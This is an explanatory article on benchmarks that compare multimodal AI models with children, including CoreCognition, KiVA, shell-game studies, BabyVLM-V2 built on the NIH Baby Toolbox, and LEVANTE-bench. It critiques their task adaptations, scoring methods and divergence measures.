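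The size of the deficit depends on which stage each ability is assigned to. CoreCognition puts tool use and understanding intentions in the last stage, but toddlers use spoons, and core knowledge researchers have found that infants understand something about other people's goals. Moving both abilities to the first stage would shrink the gap between o1's early and late scores from about 21 points to 9.

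Li's team also made the questions harder than the infant tasks they come from, because the models have adult-level knowledge. The team reports no results for children. People got only 76 percent of the spatiality questions right, although children are supposed to have this ability by the age of two. A two-year-old would surely do far worse. The label "sensorimotor" therefore describes a question's origin, and we don't know at what age a typical child could answer it.

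QVQ-72B has the opposite pattern to o1, averaging 70 percent on the first stage and 58 percent on the last. Eight of the 30 models in the published table show this pattern. Seven of the eight scored below 35 percent on intentions and above 54 percent on perspective-taking. The other 23 models all scored above 50 percent on intentions, and all but o1 scored below 45 percent on perspective-taking. Such a clean split seems more likely to come from a difference in how the two groups were tested or scored than from two kinds of development. The averages for these two abilities deserve little trust until someone explains the split.

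### Early abilities in larger models

Li and colleagues also looked at whether larger models do better, using open models with between 1 billion and 110 billion parameters. For each ability, they fitted a straight line to the models' scores against their size. Seven of the nine abilities in the first two stages improved significantly less with size than the formal operational abilities did. The exceptions were perceptual constancy and hierarchical relations. Perspective-taking got worse with size, which the researchers attribute to larger models being more likely to answer from their own viewpoint.

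The CoreCognition paper concludes that making models larger will not give them core knowledge, but its evidence is about adding parameters to models with a particular design. A typical multimodal model joins an image encoder, which turns the picture into numbers, to a much larger language model, so most of the extra parameters in a bigger model may go into language. If so, we would expect larger models to improve most on questions where language and general knowledge help, such as which tool suits a job, and less on questions that depend on seeing exactly where something is. A better image encoder might change this trend.

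### A bridge that really gets narrower

A model can also answer correctly without understanding the picture. To detect this, Li and colleagues kept the wording of 45 questions but changed the pictures so that the right answer was reversed. They call this method concept hacking.

One question, about perceptual constancy, shows a bridge running out to sea and asks about its width. The bridge has a constant width, although its edges converge in the picture. The altered picture has the same viewing angle and surroundings, but the bridge actually tapers.

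A viewer can tell the two apart because an object's width in a picture is proportional to its real width divided by its distance:

w = kW / d

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the near end of the bridge is 4 metres wide and 10 metres from the viewer, and the far end is 40 metres away. If the bridge has a constant width, the far end should look a quarter as wide as the near end. If it looks only an eighth as wide, the far end must really be 2 metres across. The edges converge in both cases, so the viewer has to judge whether they converge more than distance alone would explain.

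A model that understands perceptual constancy and sees the picture clearly should get both versions right. A model that has merely learned that distant things only seem narrower will pass the original and fail the altered version, in which the bridge really does taper. A model that takes every narrowing at face value will do the reverse. GPT-4o made the first kind of error, explaining that the converging lines were an illusion even in the altered version.

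Most models scored above chance on both versions but below people, and many did much better on one version than on the other. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on shortcuts instead of gaining understanding, but they also report no simple link between a model's size and its vulnerability to the altered pictures. The experiment has 45 pairs spread over 12 abilities, so it is better evidence of a general tendency than of a weakness in any particular ability.

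Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same habit in a larger study of one ability, *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation*. They filmed 192 standard conservation tasks, such as pouring liquid into a different glass, and matched each with a version in which the quantity really changed. A model that always answers "the same" would get every standard task right and every matched one wrong. Among 112 models, those that did better on the standard tasks tended to do worse on the matched ones (correlation −0.51). Eighty-two models got fewer than 10 percent of the pairs entirely right, while guessing among three options would give 11 percent. Six people averaged 98 percent on a sample of the individual questions.

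These results also cast doubt on QVQ-72B's score of 81 percent for conservation in CoreCognition, which looks close to the human score. A model could get much of that 81 percent by always answering that the quantity has not changed.

### Visual analogies with three-year-olds

CoreCognition has no child sample, but *KiVA* (Yiu, Qraitem and colleagues, 2024) tested 42 children aged three to five, 250 adults and four models: o1, GPT-4V and two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and MANTIS. KiVA consists of visual analogies. One pair of pictures shows an everyday object changing in colour, size or number, or being rotated or reflected, and the test-taker finds the rule and applies it to another object.

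Each problem has three steps. Suppose one toy becomes two. The test-taker first says what changed (the number), then how it changed (one more), and finally picks which of three pictures shows the same change to a different object. Test-takers skip the second step if they get the first wrong, but everyone attempts the third. Guessing would give 25 percent on the first step and 33 percent on the others. An experimenter read the questions to the children in simpler words.

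The models were good at identifying what changed. All except LLaVA-1.5 scored higher than the children at this step for colour and rotation. The models generally did worse at describing how it changed, and worse still at applying the rule. o1, the best of the four, fell behind the children on number and reflection. Even when Yiu's team gave the models the correct rule for the harder kinds of change, they often failed to apply it. Children could usually both describe a change and apply it.

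The results give mixed evidence about order. o1 made more mistakes on the kinds of problem that children also got wrong more often and that adults took longer to answer. It did best on colour and size, which human infants also notice early. This suggests that some problems are harder for both children and models, but that could be true even if they develop differently. A mirror image, for instance, may be hard for almost any system to tell from the original. Yiu and colleagues also tested a vision model trained without language, and it too did better on colour and size than on number and space.

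Results on KiVA-adults, a harder version of KiVA, suggest that models don't gain abilities in the order children do. None of the ten children who tried it scored better than chance, but o1 came close to adults on its colour problems. Yet o1 was worse than preschoolers at applying a rule about adding or removing one or two objects. A child would be unlikely to show this combination of results. The samples are small, though. The 42 children answered only two problems each for every kind of change, so their score for number has a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way.

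### Whether early abilities support later ones in models

Li and colleagues tested whether early abilities support later ones in models by correlating the models' scores on different abilities. Scores on the later abilities tended to correlate with each other, but scores on three early abilities (permanence, spatiality and continuity) correlated only weakly with most of them. They conclude that early abilities don't support later ones in models as they do in children.

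Weak correlations between early and later abilities are poor evidence that the early ones are isolated in models. In a class of ten-year-olds, object permanence would not correlate with any other ability, because every child has it. Li and colleagues also found that most of their 12 abilities predicted how well the same models did on 26 other benchmarks, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. A proper test would be to improve an early ability in a model and check whether later ones also improved.

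The argument against using a child's scale doesn't depend on that test. Even if permanence did help o1 with tool use, its scores of 57 and 98 percent show that failing the permanence questions is a poor predictor of failing the others. We therefore can't use a low score on an infant task to place a model at an infant's level or to predict what it will learn next.

A different order from children's is unsurprising, given how developers build models. Infants see and handle objects for months before they speak. Developers usually start with a language model already trained on an enormous amount of text, then train it to use the output of an image encoder. Such a model can explain what a corkscrew is for before it has processed any images.

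Models may learn language in an order closer to the human one. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes research in which language models progressed from simple to complex features during training, much as the developing brain does, possibly because the structure of language forces any learner to take that route. Researchers could look for a similar order in vision by testing one model repeatedly during training. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* with a model trained on video from children's head cameras. The model's abilities emerged in stages, but the physics test did not cover object permanence.

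### Newer models and the shell game

Some of these gaps may come from how models receive pictures or questions. When Yiu and colleagues gave o1 four separate images instead of one combined image, it did significantly better on colour, size and number, but not on rotation or reflection. Their main results for o1 already use separate images, so the combined format can't explain why it trailed the children. In CoreCognition, a short explanation of the relevant concept raised accuracy by more than 6 percent. *Cognitively-Inspired Tokens Overcome Egocentric Bias in Multimodal Models* (2026) proposes correcting a model's failures at perspective-taking by giving it extra input about which way a person or object is facing. If that input is enough to correct them, the model could already reason about viewpoints but lacked information about the scene.

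The best evidence on newer models concerns object permanence. CoreCognition tests it partly with the shell game, in which someone hides a ball under one of several cups and moves the cups around. The player has to know that the ball still exists, but also keep track of every swap.

Liu and Lee (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, separated these demands by varying the number of swaps. Most models were nearly perfect with no swaps, a condition that tests permanence alone. Gemini 3 models did worse because they often described swaps that never happened, but they too were nearly perfect when asked where the ball started. A single swap lowered scores sharply, and after five swaps every model scored close to the 33 percent expected from guessing.

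Easy videos can hide this weakness. Gemini 3 Pro scored 80 percent on cup videos from an existing benchmark, but 31 percent when Liu and Lee kept only the videos with three identical, opaque cups and at least one swap.

Liu and Lee argue that the difficulty comes from having to compute one step after another. Each swap has to be applied to the result of the last, but a model passes its input through a fixed number of layers before it starts to answer. Writing out the ball's position after each swap gives the model more steps. They prove, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory, that models of this kind can't follow arbitrarily many swaps of five or more identical objects without writing out intermediate steps. The proof doesn't cover games with three cups, but the experiments suggest a similar problem there.

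By November 2026, the best models could solve short shell games if they reasoned in writing first. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game* that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 96 percent with cups and 100 percent with cards after five swaps, but 34 percent with cups after 16. GPT-6 Sol scored 84 percent after five swaps and 78 percent after 16, but about 30 percent in both cases when it had to answer immediately. It makes little sense to interpret this difference as GPT-6 Sol gaining or losing object permanence.

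Ye, Xu and colleagues also looked inside a small model that they had trained on the game. With roughly every two extra swaps, the ball's position became readable one attention layer deeper, so the model ran out of layers after about ten swaps. They then changed the design so that each layer could reuse its own earlier results. The new version scored 99 percent on games with 50 swaps, although it had trained on games with no more than 30.

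This change also partly tests whether tracking hidden objects supports other abilities. When the researchers trained both designs on general questions about videos, the new one scored 1.8 points lower overall. It was better at questions about how things stood after an action, but 7.7 points worse at recalling the order of events.

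## BabyVLM-V2: a toddler assessment and a model trained on children's experience

A commercial model and a child have learned from very different things, so if the model does worse than the child on a test, it may be a poorer learner, or its training may have lacked something that every child experiences. Some researchers try to separate these explanations by training a model on recordings of what young children see and hear, then giving it tasks based on a toddler assessment.

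### How much language a child hears

Children hear roughly 100,000 to 1 million words a month, and at most about 30 to 40 million by age three, according to Frank (2026) in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, use a figure of 2 to 7 million words a year, or at most 84 million by age 12.

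By contrast, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its latest series of language models on more than 32 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). If four tokens make about three words, that is more than 24 trillion words, at least 600,000 times as many as a three-year-old has heard. Tan and colleagues point out that language models get much more language than people do, but much less of all other kinds of data.

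### Three children with cameras on their heads

The best-known recordings of children's experience are in SAYCam (Sullivan, Mei and colleagues, 2021). They come from only three infants, who wore a head-mounted camera for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. Vong and Lake (2026) report in *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning* that all three came from English-speaking families in the United States and Australia, and that each had a psychologist as a main caregiver.

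In *BabyVLM*, Wang, Chandra and colleagues (2025) trained a small multimodal model on 67,000 SAYCam images, each paired with something an adult said at the time. They tested it mostly on tasks they had devised. The follow-up, *BabyVLM-V2* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2026. It uses more of the SAYCam recordings and bases its tasks on an established assessment.

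For BabyVLM-V2, Wang and colleagues started with 478 hours of video. They used the clips with speech for training and kept the rest for validation and testing. The training set has 181,000 short clips and 768,000 still images, each paired with an utterance, and 63,000 sequences that alternate images and utterances. The clips come from 138 hours of video. A toddler who is awake for 11 hours a day gets that much experience in less than two weeks, so the model was trained on far less experience than any two-year-old has had.

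The words and images in the model's training data also match more consistently than those in a child's experience. The researchers kept an image only if it matched the accompanying words according to CLIP, an AI model trained on captioned images from the internet. A child has no such filter and often hears about one thing while looking at another. Without the filtering, the model's final score fell from 63.9 to 56.0 percent.

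The model combines a language model with 1.1 billion parameters and an image encoder with 300 million. Both started from random values, so neither began with knowledge from the internet. After this general training, Wang's team fine-tuned the model by training it further on 113,000 practice questions of the same types as eight of the ten test tasks.

### The NIH Baby Toolbox

The tasks come from the NIH Baby Toolbox, an iPad app released in February 2025 that assesses children aged 1 to 42 months. Researchers led by Northwestern University developed it for the US National Institutes of Health. It covers cognition, movement, and social and emotional development. For some measures, the app records where an infant looks or what a toddler touches, and for others, an adult reports what the child can do, according to NIH Toolbox's *Introducing NIH Baby Toolbox®*.

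In *NIH Baby Toolbox® methodology and norms development*, Han, Dworak and colleagues (2025) based the norms on 2,515 children in the United States, 2,042 in the English sample and 473 in the Spanish one. They weighted the sample to match the census, then modelled how the average and spread of scores change with each month of age. As evidence of validity, *Development and validation of the NIH Baby Toolbox Math measures* (2025) reports that children's scores on the mathematics measures correlate with their scores on two established assessments.

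### From the toddler's task to the model's

Wang and colleagues call their adaptation the DevCV Toolbox. The first three tasks in the table test language, the next four test executive function and memory, and the last three test mathematics.

| Task | Age in months | What the toddler does | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking while listening | 6–24 | Looks at the named picture out of two | Chooses between two photos |
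| Picture vocabulary | 25 and over | Touches the named picture out of four | Chooses from four photos |
| Localization | 1–42 | Points to a named drawing | Says which quarter of a photo an object is in |
| Left/right | 1–42 | Finds an identical picture and avoids its mirror image | Does the same with photos |
| Spatial details | 1–42 | Finds the matching flower among similar ones | Finds the matching object in photos with natural backgrounds |
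| Visual delayed response | 22–42 | Touches the wall a creature hid behind | Says where an object left the frame |
| Memory | 22–42 | Touches the animal it has not seen before | Chooses the photo it has not seen before |
| Who has more | 25–42 | Touches the larger group | Chooses the image with more objects |
| Subitizing | 25–42 | Says how many dots appeared for one second | Says how many objects are in an image between two blank ones |
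| Object counting | 25–42 | Counts up to 12 shapes | Counts up to 12 objects |

The paper says it adapts every vision-related measure, but it leaves out familiarization, which tests how an infant gets used to a repeated image. The localization, left/right and spatial details tasks are each based on one item from a longer scale.

The memory task shows how much adapting a test can change it. The toddler plays a game of feeding cartoon animals. In each of ten learning rounds, the child sees two animals, tries to touch the one that has not yet been fed, and finds out whether the choice was right. After a break of six to eight minutes, the child plays 20 test rounds without feedback. Each animal from the learning rounds appears twice, each time next to a different new animal.

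The model gets five learning rounds and ten test rounds, with photos of everyday objects instead of cartoon animals. Each round adds a written instruction and one or two images to the same conversation, and the model replies with a letter. It gets credit for remembering an object only if it answers correctly both times the object appears, so guessing would score 25 percent.

The biggest change is that there is no break, and all the earlier images are still in the model's input when it answers, as in KidGym's memory games. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their version as a test of retrieval from the input.

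Other tasks changed in less obvious ways. In the toddler's version of visual delayed response, a creature moves and hides. The model's version mostly uses clips in which the object stays still and the child wearing the camera looks away. This is a sensible use of the recordings, but a model can solve the task by working out which way the camera turned, without representing a hidden object.

### Scores

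The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the small model, three commercial models and 11 adult volunteers. "Pasted" means the researchers cut out objects and put them on a black background, and "natural" means they used whole video frames.

| Task | Small model | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adults | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture vocabulary | 32.4 | 93.7 | 95.0 | 93.8 | 91.8 | 25.0 |
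| Localization | 37.8 | 81.7 | 85.2 | 88.8 | 87.3 | 25.0 |
| Left/right | 96.4 | 89.8 | 96.0 | 68.8 | 94.5 | 33.3 |
| Spatial details | 92.8 | 92.6 | 94.5 | 90.5 | 100 | 33.3 |
| Delayed response, two options | 54.6 | 64.2 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 98.2 | 50.0 |
| Memory | 90.8 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 97.8 | 97.9 | 25.0 |
| Who has more, pasted | 99.7 | 87.9 | 88.9 | 90.6 | 98.2 | 50.0 |
| Who has more, natural | 60.5 | 79.3 | 86.6 | 71.7 | 96.4 | 50.0 |
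| Object counting | 47.3 | 39.0 | 69.1 | 77.2 | 99.1 | 8.3 |
| Overall | 63.9 | 74.6 | 87.6 | 82.5 | 93.0 | 31.8 |

(The overall figures also include two stricter or looser ways of scoring delayed response. The paper's text gives the small model's overall score as 55.2, but its results average 63.9.)

The small model beat GPT-4o at counting, left/right and comparing pasted objects, and tied with it on spatial details. It counted better because GPT-4o could rarely count past five, so its advantage came from pictures with six or more objects. Wang and colleagues say the small model outperforms GPT-4o on "Who has more" in general, but GPT-4o was 19 points ahead on the natural version. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and GPT-5 counted much better than either model.

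The small model did worst on vocabulary, where it scored little better than guessing, even though toddlers learn words for everyday things from the kind of experience that SAYCam records.

### Whether practice explains the small model's wins

The researchers trained the small model on 12,300 questions about left and right and 13,700 about counting, all made from the same children's recordings as the test. They did not train GPT-4o on such questions.

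Another commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, went from 55 to 82 percent correct on 100 of the left/right questions after it was given one solved example. The task is to pick the picture that is "the same" as the first, and a mirror image of a cup does show the same cup. A model may therefore need an example to learn that the mirror image counts as wrong.

Wang's team kept two tasks, subitizing and looking while listening, out of the practice set to see whether the small model's skills would carry over. The model scored close to chance on both. Subitizing should be easier than object counting because it uses the same kind of pictures with at most four objects. The looking-while-listening result is less revealing because the model had barely learned the related vocabulary task.

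The researchers then rebuilt the tasks from videos recorded by adults. The small model's score for spatial details fell from 92.8 to 47.1 percent, while GPT-4o's rose slightly to 94.7. GPT-4o also overtook it at counting, 62.1 to 42.1 percent. The small model stayed ahead on left/right and on comparing pasted objects, so some of what it learned about those two tasks applies beyond the three children's homes.

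The most informative test used some of the toddlers' original cartoon items. The small model got 13 of 24 "Who has more" items right, when guessing would get 12, although it had scored 99.7 percent on the pasted version of the same task. It also got 2 of 6 counting items and 3 of 12 visual items right.

Practice therefore explains most of the small model's success against GPT-4o. The recordings did contribute, because a version trained only on the practice questions scored lower, however many questions were used. But other videos might have helped just as much, so the comparison doesn't show that children's recordings are especially good training data.

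### Why the toddler norms do not apply

The Baby Toolbox norms can't be used to convert the small model's 32.4 percent for picture vocabulary into an age, because they apply to IRT ability estimates based on the original pictures, not to percentages on these photos. As with the web version of the Wechsler children's scale, nobody knows how hard the new items are for children. The result on the original "Who has more" items shows that a score on one version may reveal little about the other.

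One solution would be to give models the original items and compare their answers with the children's, item by item. Tan and colleagues note that limited access to the data and test materials prevents a full comparison of this kind, whereas their own benchmark, LEVANTE-bench, allows one. Another solution would be to test children on the new photos. Wang and colleagues have prepared child-friendly versions of three tasks for an online research platform, but they expected the study to take a couple of years. For now, the only human baseline comes from 11 adults, who each answered five or ten questions for most tasks.

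### What researchers can learn by controlling the training data

Even without norms, a model like this can help researchers study learning, because they can change its training data and retrain it. They can't do that with GPT-5, whose training data only OpenAI knows in full.

Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, used BabyView, a newer and larger set of head-camera recordings, with 2,441 hours from 48 children. Their models learned which words tend to occur with which sights, then had to choose which of four photos matched a word. All the models used the same word-learning method and differed only in their image encoder. The model scored 81.6 percent with an encoder trained on 1.7 billion internet images, and did far worse, although still better than chance, with encoders trained only on the children's videos.

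So what children see and hear contains enough information to learn many common nouns, provided that the learner can already see well. The experiment does not show how children come to see that well. They may learn to from experience, inherit part of the ability, or both.

The researchers also varied which utterances they used for training. An AI model judged that only about 10 percent of the utterances referred to something visible at that moment. Training on those alone raised the score to 88.8 percent, while training on the rest lowered it sharply.

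Success in such an experiment is more informative than failure. If a model learns a word from a child's recordings, the recordings must contain enough information for that kind of learner. But when a model fails, as the BabyVLM-V2 model mostly did with vocabulary, the cause could be too little video or the wrong kind of model. In the first BabyVLM study, a model that only matched images with words usually beat one that generated text. Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) point out in *EgoBabyVLM* that BabyVLM-V2 tested only a text-generating model, and only on the smaller SAYCam recordings.

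Matching the amount of data can also expose differences in how children and models learn. Frank used the Rasch model to describe how children's vocabularies grow, with a child's ability θ depending on age t:

θ = ξ + κ log(t / a₀) + log H

Here a₀ is a reference age, ξ is how efficiently the child learns at that age, and H is the number of waking hours in which the child learns. The important quantity is κ (kappa), because each time the child's age doubles, the odds that the child says a given word are multiplied by 2 to the power κ. Every hour of experience contributes equally if κ is 1, and later hours contribute more if κ is higher.

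In data on 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese, κ was between 10.6 and 13.3. With κ = 11, doubling a child's age multiplies the odds of saying a word by 2,048. A child with a 0.1 percent chance of saying a word at 12 months would have about a 67 percent chance at 24 months. With κ = 1, the chance at 24 months would be 0.2 percent.

Frank then trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard. Their κ was about 1 on a comparable measure based on how well they predicted each word, so their learning did not speed up even on this input. The children's figures come from parents' reports of what their children say, so part of the children's acceleration may reflect better speech rather than faster learning. Frank suggests that children's learning speeds up because their memory and processing speed improve, and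 because they use the words they already know to work out new ones.

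## LEVANTE-bench: comparing models' and children's errors in three languages

LEVANTE-bench, which Tan and colleagues released in June 2026, gives multimodal models questions that 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 have already answered, so researchers can check whether the models and children make the same mistakes. Nobody could check this for the BabyVLM-V2 model and the toddlers who took the Baby Toolbox, because they answered different questions. Other researchers can download the children's LEVANTE-bench answers once they accept a data use agreement.

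The sample is far larger than BabyVision's 80 pupils or KiVA's 42 children, and psychologists had tried out the questions on children before anyone gave them to a model. Individual answers also allow a finer comparison than total scores, because a model that is perfect at fractions but miscounts objects in a picture could get the same total as a child with the opposite strengths.

### Six tasks and 1,547 children

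The questions come from the Learning Variability Network Exchange (LEVANTE), a project the Jacobs Foundation in Zürich started to study how children's development varies. Research groups in different countries each recruit children and give them a shared set of short tests on a tablet or computer. In *Learning Variability Network Exchange (LEVANTE)*, Frank, Baumgartner and colleagues (2025) explain that they wanted tests that were brief, reliable, free to use and suitable for many cultures. Few existing tests met every requirement, and the researchers altered many of them so much that they consider them essentially new tests. Evidence for the older tests therefore doesn't automatically apply to the altered versions, so LEVANTE had to collect its own.

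*Creation and validation of the LEVANTE core tasks* reports on nine tasks and 1,034 children in Colombia, Germany and Canada. According to LEVANTE, scores rise with age and correlate with other measures as expected. To check stability, children in Germany repeated a test after a week to a month, and the project aimed for a correlation above 0.60 between the two sets of scores. At 0.60, a typical child's score would be off by about 0.6 standard deviations, which is good enough for averages over hundreds of children but not for decisions about one child. LEVANTE describes the evidence as initial and the tasks as still in development.

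Tan and colleagues chose six tasks that suit multiple-choice testing of models.

| Task | What the child does | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Recognises and compares numbers, does sums and fractions | 4 |
| Matrix reasoning | Chooses the picture that completes a three-by-three pattern | 4 |
| Theory of mind | Answers a question about what someone in a story believes or feels | 2 to 4 |
| Mental rotation | Picks the turned copy of a shape and rejects its mirror image | 2 |
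| Sentence understanding | Matches a sentence to a picture | 4 |
| Vocabulary | Matches a word to a picture | 4 |

The children gave 309,108 answers, about 200 each. In Colombia, 1,020 children took the tests at school, while 339 in Germany took them at home and 188 in Canada took them in a laboratory. Most children took several tasks, which makes the tasks easier to compare. If different children had taken mathematics and vocabulary, mathematics might look harder only because a weaker group took it.

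The researchers tested 22 models. Nineteen were open models with 256 million to 38 billion parameters, and three were commercial: GPT 5.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash.

### Estimating answers the children never gave

Comparing a model's percentage of correct answers with a child's would be misleading because the LEVANTE tests are adaptive. Each child answers only questions chosen to suit them, while a model answers every question in the bank.

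Tan's team therefore used the Rasch model to estimate how each child would have done on the whole bank, including questions the child never received. For example, if three questions have difficulties of −1, 1 and 3, a child with an ability of 0 has chances of 73, 27 and 5 percent of answering them correctly, ignoring lucky guesses, for an average of 35 percent. A child with an ability of 2 has chances of 95, 73 and 27 percent, for an average of 65 percent. Averages like these can be fairly compared with a model's percentage of correct answers.

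The estimates depend on the difficulty value assigned to each question, and some of LEVANTE's early values were poor. Xiao (2026) reports in *When Your Ruler Is Wrong* that the project launched its adaptive tests with values from small pilot samples and, in some cases, placeholders. The 342 mathematics questions shared only 23 difficulty values. If the software treats a hard question as easy, a child who gets it wrong loses too much credit and then receives a poorly chosen next question.

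The project later recalculated the scores of 2,657 children using better estimates of question difficulty. Mental rotation scores moved by an average of nearly two points on the ability scale. For matrix reasoning, the correlation between score and age rose from 0.37 to 0.50, which suggests that the new scores are better, since reasoning improves with age. Recalculating can't change which questions a child received, but Xiao's simulations suggest that this is the smaller problem. For LEVANTE-bench, Tan and colleagues sort children into ability bands one point wide, so a two-point shift could put some children in the wrong band if it were uneven. If all the scores in a task moved together, the same children would stay together in a band.

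### Hard tasks for models

Larger models were generally more accurate on every task except mental rotation, and they did well on vocabulary, sentence understanding and mathematics. GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got every mathematics question in the item-by-item comparison right. All the models were less accurate on matrix reasoning, and on mental rotation they all scored close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

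On the rotation task, guessing can easily be mistaken for ability. In a preliminary test, three models with extra training in spatial reasoning each scored 59.0 percent, the same score a model gets by always picking one position when the order of the options is fixed. With the prompts their developers recommend, the three models scored between 38.6 and 48.2 percent. Tan and colleagues tried many other prompts and found none that reliably beat chance after correcting for position. In the main experiment they shuffled the options, so a preference for one position could not raise a model's score.

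The researchers point out that special-purpose image networks can solve mental rotation problems, so the weakness is one of current multimodal models, not of all systems that process images. Multimodal models still had it in mid-2026. *Spatial-IQ* (2026) tested eight newer models on shapes turned by 90 degrees, and accuracy ranged from 3.5 percent for a GLM model to 40.1 percent for a Claude model. These percentages are not comparable with LEVANTE's because the questions differ, but even the best model answered fewer than half the questions correctly.

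Models have improved more on visual puzzles in general. In *VRIQ* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 53.1 percent across five categories of visual reasoning, while 17 other models of various sizes and ages averaged 26.8. The three leading models averaged 72.2 percent in their best category and 34.6 in their worst. LEVANTE-bench's matrix scores probably understate what the newest models can do, but measuring by how much would require running the task again.

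Tan and colleagues also tested whether tasks that are hard for children are hard for models. They correlated each model's accuracy on the six tasks with the children's estimated accuracy. The correlations were positive and tended to be higher for larger and more accurate models. To set a ceiling for these correlations, the researchers split the children into two random halves a thousand times and correlated the two halves' accuracy. Even the commercial models' correlations were significantly below this ceiling, mainly because the models were so good at vocabulary and so bad at mental rotation.

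With only six tasks, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to differ significantly from zero, and one unusual task can change it a lot. Without mental rotation, the commercial models might have looked much more like children.

### Hard questions within a task

A second comparison avoids this problem because each task has dozens or hundreds of questions. Tan and colleagues calculated the share of a model's runs that were correct on each question, then correlated these shares with how easy the questions were for children. Most of the correlations were positive but small, and they were slightly larger for bigger models.

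A small correlation here does not always mean that different questions are hard for a model and for children. If a model gives the same answer on every run and misses only the 5 percent of questions that children find hardest, its mistakes fit the children's difficulties as well as possible. But if those difficulties follow the normal curve, the correlation is only about 0.47, because the model's score is identical on the other 95 percent of questions. Tan and colleagues could not calculate a correlation for GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in mathematics, because neither model made any mistakes and so their scores did not vary between questions.

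The results by question type are better evidence of a real disagreement. Compared with models, children were relatively good at addition and at finding a missing number, and relatively bad at multiplication and fractions. The hardest mathematics questions for models involved counting objects in a picture. Most five-year-olds have not yet had a lesson on fractions, whereas a model's training text contains many worked examples. How hard children find a fraction question therefore depends partly on what their school has taught them, while how hard a counting question is for a model seems to depend on how well it processes the picture.

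In mental rotation, children did better on flat shapes than on solid ones, while models did better on solid ones. But when all the models score close to chance, a difference between two types of question may be mostly luck. In sentence understanding, the types of question that were hard for children were mostly hard for models too.

Tan and colleagues conclude that questions may work differently for models and children, especially in reasoning. If so, measurement invariance fails. For example, a Rasch model fitted to an AI model's answers could estimate that its ability in mathematics equals the average nine-year-old's. That score predicts that the child will succeed at counting and have trouble with fractions, but it would predict the wrong things about the AI model.

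### Measuring the match between wrong answers

The third comparison looks at which wrong answers children and models choose. In an invented example, a vocabulary question gives the word "puddle" and pictures of a puddle, a pond, a raincoat and a spoon. A child who picks the pond probably knows roughly what the word means, while a model that picks the spoon may have failed to interpret the word at all, or to recognise the pictures. Both answers count the same in a total score.

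Tan and colleagues compare response distributions, meaning the share of children and the share of a model's runs that choose each option. The method comes from DevBench, a 2024 benchmark of language tasks by several of the same researchers. They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D_KL = Σ dₖ ln(dₖ / mₖ)

Here dₖ is the share of children who choose option k, mₖ is the share of runs in which the model chooses it, and Σ sums over all the options. The result, measured in nats, is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

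Suppose 70 percent of the children choose the puddle, 15 percent the pond, 10 percent the raincoat and 5 percent the spoon. In ten runs, a model chooses the puddle seven times and each of the other pictures once. The puddle and the raincoat add nothing to the divergence, because the model's shares match the children's. The pond adds 0.15 × ln(0.15/0.1), or 0.06, and the spoon adds 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.1), or −0.03. The divergence is therefore about 0.03 nats, which means the model's choices are very close to the children's.

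A second model chooses the puddle seven times, the pond twice, the raincoat once and the spoon never. It prefers the pond among the wrong answers, as the children do, so it arguably resembles them more. But the formula now divides by zero for the spoon. Tan and colleagues prevent this by adding 10⁻¹², a millionth of a millionth, to every share. The spoon then contributes

0.05 × ln(0.05 / 10⁻¹²) = 1.23

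and the total is 1.19 nats, more than 40 times the first model's. For an option that 10 percent of children choose and the model never does, the penalty is 0.1 × ln(0.1/10⁻¹²), or about 2.5 nats.

Zeros often arise by chance. A model that would choose the spoon 5 percent of the time in the long run has a 60 percent chance of never choosing it in ten runs (0.95¹⁰). The children's shares can be just as unreliable, because the researchers keep any question that a band of children answered at least ten times. In a band with ten answers, one child's mistake makes up 10 percent of the distribution and adds 2.5 nats to the divergence of a model that never makes the same mistake.

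DevBench's method suited a different kind of model, so it ran into this problem less. *EgoBabyVLM*, which used DevBench, calculated how similar each picture was to the words and converted the similarities into probabilities with softmax, a function that never gives an option exactly zero. Most models in LEVANTE-bench return one letter per run, so the researchers have to count answers across runs, and an option that is never picked gets a count of zero. More runs would help, but Tan and colleagues note that repeated sampling already takes far more computing than an ordinary benchmark.

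### Whether small models make young children's mistakes

Tan and colleagues sorted the children into ability bands and calculated the divergence within each band. Without this step, the comparison would be unfair, because an adaptive test gives the hard questions mostly to more able children. In mathematics, sentence understanding and theory of mind, larger models were closer to more able children, while the smallest were closer to less able children, who were often younger. The researchers describe this as small models matching the errors of less able children, as they had found in DevBench.

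The divergence depends on both how often a model is wrong and which wrong answers it chooses, so the finding may not mean that a small model is a rough stand-in for a young child. The table separates the two effects with two imaginary models that share no misconceptions with children. One is always right, and the other chooses all four options equally often. The first figure in each row of children's answers is for the right option. The third column corrects for zeros more gently, by adding half an answer to each option in ten runs.

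| Children's answers (percent) | Always right | Always right, gentler correction | Guesses evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 25, 20, 15 | 15.3 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| 70, 15, 10, 5 | 7.4 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| 97, 1, 1, 1 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 1.22 |

The guessing model is closest to the weakest children. When the correction is 10⁻¹², the model that is always right is closer than the guessing model only to the strongest children. With the gentler correction, it is also closer to the children in the middle row. The choice of a tiny constant can therefore decide which model looks more like children of middling ability.

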